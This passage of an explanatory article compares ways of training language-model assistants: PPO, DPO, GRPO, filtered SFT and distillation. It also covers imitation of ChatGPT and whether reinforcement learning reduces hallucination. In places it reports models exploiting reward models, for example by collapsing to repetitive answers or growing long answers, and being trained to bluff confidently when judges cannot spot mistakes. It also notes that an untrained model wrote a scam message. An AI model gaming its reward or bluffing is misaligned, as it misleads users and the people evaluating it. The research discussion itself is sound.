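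The programming results favour PPO most, but they are the least relevant to assistants. PPO's reward came from running each program against tests, so it didn't need a learned reward model. The model trained with DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and it ended up writing meaningless code.

PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems in an easier programming set, a model trained with a basic version of PPO solved 18.0 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for the SFT model. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised PPO's result to 44.4 percent. A model trained with iterative DPO solved 34.2 percent. PPO's settings therefore made more difference here than the choice between tuned PPO and iterative DPO.

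Even iterative DPO is an imperfect control, because it refreshes its answers only between rounds, while PPO does so throughout training. Lanchantin and colleagues removed this difference by varying how often DPO refreshed its answers. They compared it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a descendant of PPO that does without a value function and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. All versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant. One set of models trained on maths with a program checking the answers, and another on users' requests to ChatGPT with a reward model scoring the responses:

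| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, new answers every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use versions of GPT-4 to judge how well a model follows instructions. Fully online DPO did better than GRPO on one and worse on the other, and the two methods were nearly equal on maths. This is the clearest evidence that the policy gradient adds little once a model trains on fresh answers. The answers don't have to be completely fresh, since refreshing them only once every 100 updates still gave 58.9 percent on maths.

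Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO used answers sampled from the starting model and scored by a reward model, which is almost exactly what Swamy and colleagues called online DPO, so the two studies measured different steps. Swamy and colleagues measured the effect of training a model on its own answers instead of a fixed set of other models' answers, which added 10 to 12 points on summaries. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of continuing to replace the model's answers as it changes, which added 30 points on AlpacaEval. Some of the 30 points may reflect the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher, since answers grew longer during online training. However, AlpacaEval corrects for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues allowed for it when choosing which version of each model to test.

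### When fresh answers matter

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that fresh answers help under some conditions but not others. They used artificial rewards based only on an answer's length, so that they always knew the best answer. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and PPO learned faster and did better when its samples came from a more recent version of the policy. The age of the samples made almost no difference in another task, where the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote often.

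Learning from bad answers also helped when the best answers were rare, where DPO clearly beat SFT on the preferred answers. The two did about equally well when the best answers were common. On-policy DPO, which both trains on the model's own answers and learns from bad ones, beat PPO, offline DPO and supervised training on fresh samples in the tasks where the model had to move far from its starting point. Tajwar and colleagues cautioned that this didn't mean it would always beat PPO.

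This may explain some of the disagreement about whether assistants need reinforcement learning. If a model already tends to answer well and training only has to make it more consistent, a fixed dataset may be enough. If people prefer answers that the model seldom writes, it has to move toward them in steps, and each step needs answers that the model doesn't produce until it has taken the previous one. Tajwar and colleagues think the second case is common, because people tend to prefer longer answers than models usually give. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a general set of instructions, fresh samples helped, as expected.

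### Supervised training on the best answers

If fresh answers matter most, a laboratory could repeat SFT on the model's highest-scoring samples throughout training, an experiment missing from InstructGPT. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) tried this with LLaMA-7B. For each prompt, the model wrote a batch of answers, such as 16, and a reward model picked the best. The model then took one training step on those answers, with a KL penalty, before writing the next batch.

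Starting from a model already trained to follow instructions, SuperHF scored higher than PPO on a reward model that neither had trained against. When GPT-4 compared the answers of eight models, SuperHF also had the highest overall rating, while the ratings of both PPO models fell. But GPT-4's preferences were circular. It preferred SuperHF to Alpaca, an assistant trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and Alpaca to a model trained by SFT on the preferred answers in the original comparisons, yet it preferred the SFT model to SuperHF. The overall rating is therefore weak evidence that SuperHF was the better assistant.

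SuperHF was easier to use. While searching for good settings, Mukobi and colleagues found that reward rose in 85 percent of SuperHF's training runs and only 15 percent of PPO's. They had also spent months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to work. With the best settings for each, the two were about equally stable. SuperHF took around six times as long to train because it wrote more answers at every step. Without the KL penalty, the SuperHF model got higher rewards but began to give nearly the same answer to different prompts, so supervised training can exploit a reward model too.

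The comparison shows that a small team could do better with filtered SFT than with the PPO it managed to get working, but not that filtered SFT beats PPO at its best. Xu and colleagues' experience with batch sizes suggests that an ordinary PPO implementation can fall far short of a good one.

*RAFT* (2023) describes another method of this kind, which repeatedly trains the model on the best of several sampled answers. Because the model generates answers in one stage and is trained on them in another, the method needs less memory than PPO, and developers can check the chosen answers for signs that the model is exploiting the reward model.

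Filtered SFT is partway to reinforcement learning because its data come from the policy. Tajwar and colleagues show that this changes what the training does. Suppose the ideal policy $\pi^*$ divides its probability equally between two good answers. SFT on a fixed set of samples from $\pi^*$ minimises $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi]$, which is infinite for a model that always gives the first answer, so the model has to spread its probability over both. RLHF minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$, which is only $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for the same model, so the model can settle on one good answer and avoid bad ones. Tajwar and colleagues prove that reward-weighted SFT on fresh samples also works in this second direction.

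Tang and colleagues trained models by SFT on the better of two answers. On most tasks, training on the policy's own answers worked better than training on the fixed dataset. This time, the saved answers from an online run worked about as well when shuffled, so the variety of answers seemed to matter more than their timing.

With filtered SFT, the model still learns nothing from its bad answers, which was a disadvantage in Tajwar and colleagues' harder tasks and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment on summaries. For assistants, then, SFT on fixed examples probably works worst, SFT on the model's own best answers works better, and methods that also use its worst answers work best. PPO is one of these last methods, but so is online DPO.

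### Do the lessons carry over from maths to assistants?

Some researchers argue more broadly that reinforcement learning teaches general skills, whereas SFT teaches a model to repeat its examples. Chu, Zhai and colleagues make this claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Swamy and colleagues cite its experiments on visual reasoning as evidence that a learned or built-in judge handles unfamiliar problems better than a policy that learned only from examples. They also caution that policies can exploit a reward model's mistakes, so reward models don't seem to generalise very well either.

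This objection matters more for assistants than for maths. A program that checks answers remains correct however strange the model's working becomes, so developers can train against it for a long time. A reward model for conversation doesn't have this advantage, and Tang and colleagues' preference models grew less accurate during online training. Reinforcement learning could therefore generalise better than SFT on maths but no better on requests for advice.

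A related claim is that reinforcement learning makes models forget less of what they could already do. Training on a model's own answers may help with this, since Tang and colleagues' online policies performed better than the offline ones at the same distance from the SFT model, and a smaller change should, other things being equal, disturb fewer other abilities. But Mukobi and colleagues found no significant loss of general ability with either PPO or SuperHF, so PPO showed no advantage in their experiment.

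Training on fresh answers certainly doesn't prevent forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues tested what happened to each skill when online DPO trained the other:

| Training with online DPO | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7% | 34.9 |
| Users' requests only | 35.0% | 50.4 |
| Maths, then users' requests | 33.3% | 61.2 |
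| Users' requests, then maths | 54.7% | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1 |

Training on users' requests made the model much worse at maths, and erased all the gains of a model trained on maths first. Training on maths raised the Arena-Hard score by only about a third as much as training on requests did. Even that may overstate how much maths training improves conversation, since Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the test includes maths and programming questions. They didn't run SFT on the same material, so SFT might have caused more or less forgetting. Mixing the two kinds of training preserved both skills, which suggests that a model's abilities depend at least as much on what developers reward as on whether they use reinforcement learning.

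## What does copying an already aligned model prove?

In 2023, research groups with small budgets began making assistants by fine-tuning base models on answers from ChatGPT and OpenAI's other models. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. It needed no reinforcement learning, and some of the students seemed nearly as good as their teachers. But most of the teachers had been trained with RLHF, so it isn't obvious that the students are evidence that RLHF was unnecessary.

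### Learning from text or from probabilities

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Tanzania and the answer so far reads "The capital is". A teacher model might assign a probability of 0.90 to "Dodoma", the correct next token, 0.05 to "Dar", the start of "Dar es Salaam", and 0.05 to all other tokens combined. The simplest kind of distillation samples an answer from the teacher and runs SFT on it. Nine times out of ten, the student trains on "Dodoma" and gets no information about the alternatives.

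The other kind uses all the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, training minimises

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_T(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big]=\sum_{v}\pi_T(v\mid h)\log\frac{\pi_T(v\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid h)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $h$ the prompt and the answer so far, and $v$ each token in the vocabulary. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, note that this gives the student a richer signal than text does. Given enough samples, though, both kinds aim at the same result. ChatGPT's imitators had to use text because OpenAI didn't reveal the probabilities.

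### The imitators of 2023

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) began with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They used these as examples to prompt text-davinci-003, OpenAI's PPO-trained model, which produced 52,000 more. The data cost less than $500, and fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on it cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from the fine-tuned model, Alpaca, with answers from text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. However, Alpaca made up facts more often than one might guess from that score. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

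Later that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) described a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training cost about $300. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the scoring was generous, since even plain LLaMA, with no assistant training, got 74 percent of Vicuna's total.

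Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked whether such models were really close to ChatGPT. They trained their own imitators, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of data. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. A test of factual knowledge, Natural Questions, gave a very different result:

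| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. General imitation made the models less accurate, while imitation on similar questions closed much of the gap.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13 percent of the time, the imitator trained on the most data 81 percent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 percent. Nearly all of that imitator's answers had an authoritative tone, and crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the mistakes in them.

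This is less of a problem for supervised training than the paper's title suggests. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the missing knowledge to weaker base models, and larger base models helped far more than extra imitation data. PPO presumably wouldn't have given LLaMA 13B ChatGPT's knowledge either. The imitators learned to follow instructions, and they produced less toxic text because they picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining requests. Developers use RLHF for both. Honesty is the exception, because a model that copies answers beyond its own knowledge may learn to guess.

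### Copying the teacher's judgments

A teacher can also supply preference data. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama-2-70B-chat, an RLHF model ten times its size.

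The comparison isn't a fair test of RLHF because the two models were built on different base models. GPT-4 also both supplied the ratings and judged the benchmark, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that it favours models distilled from it. They did not train their model for safety, and when they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

Their comparison of training stages, all on Mistral 7B, is more useful:

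| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT alone | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO helped on MT-Bench but made no clear difference on AlpacaEval. More SFT on the best answers made the model worse. As in the experiments on summaries, the rejected answers seem to have been useful.

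There is another possible reason for DPO's advantage. The SFT data came from GPT-3.5, whereas the ratings came from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage therefore changed the source of the information as well as the training method. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, separated the two. They took about 46,000 prompts and trained each of several base models in three ways:

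- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then DPO on the rest. GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

With GPT-4 as the judge, feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers for most base models. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well as feedback or better, and adding feedback after that SFT brought little or no further gain. Using Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the gains from AI feedback were "virtually entirely" due to the weaker teacher in the SFT stage.

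In the experiments, feedback clearly beat SFT only when the judge was stronger than the model that wrote the SFT data and the base model was good enough to benefit. Llama 7B gained little even when it learned from comparisons of Mistral 7B's answers, while Mistral 7B learned nearly as well from comparisons of Llama's answers as from comparisons of its own.

A toy example shows why a judge can be less useful than a teacher. If 100 possible answers are ranked from worst to best, the teacher's are typically around the 80th and the student's around the 40th. A judge that compares the student's answers moves it towards the best of them, but they hardly ever include very good ones. Copying the teacher takes the student to around the 80th directly. If the student could already write some answers better than the teacher's, the judge's feedback could take it further than copying would.

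Sharma and colleagues used DPO in their main experiments. They also tried PPO on Mistral 7B, where it gained at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and roughly 20 for SFT on GPT-4's answers. They thought their limited computing budget might explain PPO's poor result, so it is weak evidence of what well-tuned reinforcement learning could do.

The experiment compares two ways of getting information out of GPT-4 more than two algorithms, because the DPO models in the main comparison never saw an answer that GPT-4 had written. The result also doesn't carry over directly to human feedback, as the researchers warned. GPT-4 writes a full answer as easily as it judges one, but people who write answers for pay may lack the time or knowledge to write good ones, yet still recognise and prefer a detailed answer. In InstructGPT, the demonstrations were mostly short, so the people judging answers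 were in effect better than the people writing them, and feedback should help most in that situation.

### The argument from distillation

The case against reinforcement learning that people might build on Alpaca and Vicuna has four steps:

1. These models learned only by SFT.
2. They behave much like assistants that OpenAI trained with RLHF.
3. Therefore SFT on suitable examples is enough to teach that behaviour.
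4. Therefore a laboratory can produce that behaviour without reinforcement learning.

The first step is true. The second is true of style and following instructions but less so of accuracy, and neither project tested safety thoroughly. The third step follows if the second is limited in this way.

Supervised training on an aligned model's answers shows that imitation can pass on its behaviour. It doesn't show that anyone could have found that behaviour without reinforcement learning, because the models that supplied the examples were trained with it. Text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, and Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 as RLHF models.

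But a teacher that went through reinforcement learning may not have needed it. OpenAI's RLHF models also learned from demonstrations, and some of what Alpaca copied may have come from those. One could test this by training two copies of the same base model, one on the teacher's outputs from before reinforcement learning and the other on its outputs from after. If the two copies behaved alike, the teacher's reinforcement learning would have contributed little that imitation can pass on.

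### Teachers without reinforcement learning

A more direct reply is to look for good assistants whose training did not depend, even indirectly, on an RL-trained model. Anthropic's context-distilled model of 2021 is one example, since its teacher was only a base model with a prompt. It shows that distillation can start without reinforcement learning. It does not show that distillation reaches the same quality, since crowdworkers later preferred Anthropic's RLHF models.

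LIMA, which learned mostly from examples that people wrote, beat a version of Alpaca built on the same base model, even though Alpaca's examples came from an RLHF model. Tunstall and colleagues list Guanaco 65B as trained by ordinary SFT rather than distillation. It scored 6.41 on MT-Bench, not far below Llama-2-70B-chat's 6.86, though the two were built on different base models.

Distillation works even with purely supervised teachers. In their main tests, Agarwal and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained only by SFT to teach smaller T5 models, which got better at summarising, translating and solving maths problems. These tasks are narrower than being an assistant, but the results show that the method doesn't depend on how the teacher acquired its abilities.

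Such examples are harder to find among newer base models. Gudibande and colleagues could collect their imitation data for free because people had already posted so many ChatGPT conversations online. If a base model was trained on web pages from 2023 or later, its training data probably includes some of these conversations. If SFT on human-written examples then turns it into a good assistant, OpenAI's reinforcement learning may have contributed to the result. Anthropic's 2021 experiment doesn't have this problem because it predates ChatGPT.

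So distillation adds little to the case that a usable assistant never needed reinforcement learning, which the human-written data already supported. It did make good demonstrations cheaper. After 2022, a group could buy them from an existing assistant for a few hundred dollars, whereas OpenAI had previously had to pay people to write them.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Like other training on a fixed dataset, ordinary distillation gives the student no practice in continuing its own text. On-policy distillation has the student write the answers and the teacher score every token. The score, or reward, for a token $y_t$ that follows the text $h_t$ is

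$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)$$

It is negative when the student found the token more probable than the teacher did. Returning to Tanzania, suppose the student gives "Dar" a probability of 0.70, "Dodoma" 0.20 and everything else 0.10. It samples the wrong city:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dar | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
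| es | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Salaam | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The penalty falls on the token where the answer went wrong. The rest of the name gets no penalty, since the teacher would also have continued "Dar" that way. If the student had written "Dodoma", the reward would have been $\log(0.90/0.20)\approx 1.50$. RLHF, by contrast, typically gives one score to the whole answer, and the algorithm has to estimate which tokens were responsible for it.

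Averaging the reward over the student's own choices and reversing the sign gives the reverse KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T]$. If we treat all the other tokens as one, it is

$$0.70\times 2.64-0.20\times 1.50+0.10\times 0.69\approx 1.62$$

at the position where the student names the city. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.30 for "Dar" and 0.60 for "Dodoma", the divergence falls to about 0.36. It reaches zero when student and teacher agree completely.

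On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from the developers of Qwen3, who started with a small model that solved 55.0 percent of the problems in a maths competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in about 1,800. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Other developers, including those of MiMo and GLM-5, have also adopted the method, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026).

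This method imitates a teacher, but it also resembles reinforcement learning because the student samples from its current policy. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that the usual update is a policy gradient. Thinking Machines implemented the method by changing one line of ordinary reinforcement learning code, replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the teacher.

The objectives match as well. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability under a reference model to get

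$$-\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

On-policy distillation optimizes the RLHF objective with $\beta=1$ and a reward equal to the log-ratio between the teacher and the reference model, the same form of reward that DPO uses implicitly. If the teacher is the best possible policy for some reward model, on-policy distillation and RLHF have the same optimum. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) shows that, in this ideal case, even the first updates of the two methods point in the same direction and differ only in size.

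Yang and colleagues also tried giving the reward more weight than the KL penalty. This pushes the student past the teacher, further in the direction that the teacher differs from the reference model. They made several teachers by applying reinforcement learning to copies of the student in separate fields of maths and programming. A single student trained with the extra reward weight outperformed all of these teachers, which would not be expected from simple imitation.

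But one can also run on-policy distillation without a policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as imitation learning with an expert that can be queried during training. They treat the student's sampled text as fixed and compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so the loss is differentiable, as in SFT. The only parts of the 2022 recipe that this version keeps are the starting SFT model and sampling from the current policy.

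Whether reinforcement learning was necessary depends more on the source of the reward than on the form of the update. A reward model can give a high score to an answer better than any that an existing model usually writes, and reinforcement learning can then make such answers common. Standard on-policy distillation only moves the student towards an existing teacher. That teacher may have been trained with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't have to be. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student itself with access to extra information. If that information were a prompt describing how an assistant should behave, the method would be an on-policy version of Anthropic's context distillation and wouldn't copy an RLHF model.

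## Did reinforcement learning make assistants more truthful, and what did it damage?

A student model that copies a better-informed teacher may learn to state things it doesn't know. In an April 2023 talk at Berkeley, John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and co-invented PPO, argued that human-written demonstrations have the same effect and that reinforcement learning could correct it. If he was right, assistants needed reinforcement learning to become honest, even if they could have learned to be helpful from examples.

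### Why imitation might teach a model to guess

The Decoder reported an example from Schulman in which a contractor writes the correct answer, "Solo", to a question about the title of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo. If the base model learned about the film in pretraining, SFT trains it to answer from what it has learned. If it didn't, SFT may train it to produce a plausible title when it has no information. The contractor can't tell which is happening, because nobody has a list of what the model has learned.

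Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, had made a similar argument in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. People ask for information when they lack it. A model that imitates a well-informed person asks as rarely as that person does, even when it knows less. It guesses instead, then acts as confidently as if it had been told the answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) explained Schulman's argument in more detail and limited it to questions the model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes requests to summarise a supplied text or write a story. Goldberg claimed that developers must use reinforcement learning for those questions. A model that makes up answers will mostly get them wrong, so over many questions a reward for correct answers discourages it from making them up. According to Schulman, SFT can teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement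 learning can teach it when to do so.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −2. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-2)=3p-2$$

points for answering. This is more than 0 only if $p$ is greater than two thirds. If a wrong answer costs nothing, it always pays to guess:

| Chance of being right | Expected score if wrong answers earn −2 | Expected score if wrong answers earn 0 | "I don't know" |
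|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | +0.7 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.0 | +0.67 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.7 | +0.1 | 0 |

More generally, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{r_{\text{abstain}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where each $r$ is the reward for that kind of response. The developer never needs to know what the model knows. But the rewards have to be right. If judges can't spot a confident mistake and like it better than an admission of ignorance, $r_{\text{wrong}}$ is higher than $r_{\text{abstain}}$, the threshold falls below zero, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to bluff.

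Goldberg also used "reinforcement learning" broadly, to mean any training that relies on an external score of the model's own answers. This includes online DPO and SFT on filtered samples, so even if his argument is correct, it doesn't show that PPO was necessary.

### Do unfamiliar facts cause hallucination?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether SFT on unfamiliar facts makes a model hallucinate more. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, simple factual questions many times with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

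The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training set consisted of unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0 percent, before the model had learned most of those facts. It fell to 38.8 percent once the model had learned them all. When the whole set consisted of unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent. Accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

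This supports Schulman's warning, but the practical risk is smaller than it looks from those last figures. When training stopped at the peak, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set made little difference. The experiment also used only one model.

The damage may have a different cause from the one Schulman proposed. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After 10,000 facts, accuracy on real places had fallen from its peak by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 points with codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes. If SFT on unknown facts taught a general habit of guessing, both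 kinds of name should have done similar harm.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there too. They prevented most of this interference without reinforcement learning by adding a KL penalty to SFT that kept the model close to an earlier version of itself. In their main experiment on real facts, the penalty reduced the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

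The harm was also milder with ordinary assistant training. The same model answered 82.0 percent of factual test questions correctly before training, 79.5 percent after SFT on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples, and 85.2 percent after SFT with the KL penalty.

Both studies mostly measured whether a model loses facts it learned in pretraining. Schulman was at least as concerned with whether a model makes up answers to questions it could never answer correctly, instead of responding that it doesn't know. A model could retain every fact from pretraining and still make up such answers, so the interference result weakens his explanation of one kind of hallucination but doesn't settle whether he was right about the other.

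### Supervised training can teach "I don't know"

As a remedy, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to all the unknown training questions with "I don't know" and ran SFT as before. The model now answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. More training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

Under the scoring rule above, the results are:

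| SFT data | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | −0.71 |
| Unknown answers replaced | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | −0.09 |

So SFT can teach a model when to abstain, at least on short factual questions. The model gave up some correct answers but avoided many more wrong ones. It still guessed too often under this scoring rule, because its score was below the 0 it would have received for never answering.

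Goldberg had thought this would be hard because developers don't know what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues found out by sampling, with 170 runs of the model for each question. Their labels therefore came from checking the model's own answers, as does the information used in reinforcement learning. Ordinary demonstrations lack this check, but a developer can use its results with or without a policy gradient.

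Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled several answers from a model, estimated the accuracy of each automatically, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more accurate ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model made 58 percent fewer factual errors in biographies than Llama-2-chat, an RLHF model, and 40 percent fewer on medical questions. Llama-2-chat was trained for many aims besides accuracy, so the result is stronger evidence for choosing comparisons by accuracy than for using DPO instead of PPO.

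### What rewards did in practice

InstructGPT offers some support for Schulman. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. In one version, the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. These are the results for the largest models:

| Model | Plain prompt: true | Plain prompt: true and informative | Told to abstain if unsure: true | Told to abstain if unsure: true and informative |
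|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| SFT | 52% | 27% | 85% | 21% |
| PPO | 76% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
| PPO with pretraining text | 71% | 69% | 61% | 32% |

The SFT model seems to have learned to abstain without learning when to do so. When told to abstain if unsure, it rarely gave a false answer, but about two thirds of its answers were true but uninformative. The PPO model made fewer false statements and gave nearly three times as many useful answers.

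PPO may not explain all of the improvement. The SFT model went through the demonstrations 16 times, whereas the PPO models started from a version that had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that long SFT can itself harm accuracy. Resisting a popular misconception is also a different skill from recognising a gap in one's knowledge. The model in the last row, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, lost much of PPO's advantage when told to abstain if unsure.

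Commenters on Goldberg's post pointed to another result from the same paper. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, PPO models made up information more often than SFT models, though less often than GPT-3. One commenter replied that this was true only of the largest models, and by a small margin. The result shows that RLHF didn't reduce every kind of hallucination, but it doesn't refute Goldberg, who had excluded tasks of this kind.

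Training with a reward doesn't always make a model's confidence more accurate, either. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and that post-training made the match much worse. By Gao's argument, reinforcement learning should have improved the match. The report doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

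Schulman explained in his talk that RLHF might fall short because a reward model trained on preferences doesn't reliably measure how much worse a false answer is. Labelers often lack the information to check a statement, so they reward what sounds right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about confident, fluent answers and applies it to DPO as well as RLHF.

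Standard tests add to the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A developer who selects models by these scores will favour models that guess, whatever the training algorithm. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A threshold of two thirds gives the penalty of 2 used above.

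They also trace hallucination back to pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the dates follow no pattern it could learn. On this account, the problem exists before post-training starts, and grading makes it persist.

Researchers have since tried rewards like the one in the worked example and found them as hard to set as Goldberg expected. According to *KARL* (2026), a right-or-wrong reward makes models more accurate but stops them from ever abstaining. A fixed three-way reward can instead make the model abstain on every question. Early in training, all of a model's attempted answers to a hard question are often wrong. GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so if the other responses in the group are abstentions, it makes abstaining more likely, even when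 abstaining earns only slightly more than a wrong answer. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind.

These failures are avoidable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models, and that first training the model on supervised examples of abstaining could help. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for reinforcement learning. It rewarded responses only if they passed a check against retrieved documents, which reduced hallucination more than SFT or DPO did and preserved the model's general abilities.

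The gain in truthfulness comes mainly from scoring the model's own answers for truth. Reinforcement learning is a good way to use these scores, and may be the best, but SFT and DPO can use them too. InstructGPT's reward model instead scored answers by how much people would prefer them.

### When the reward stops measuring quality

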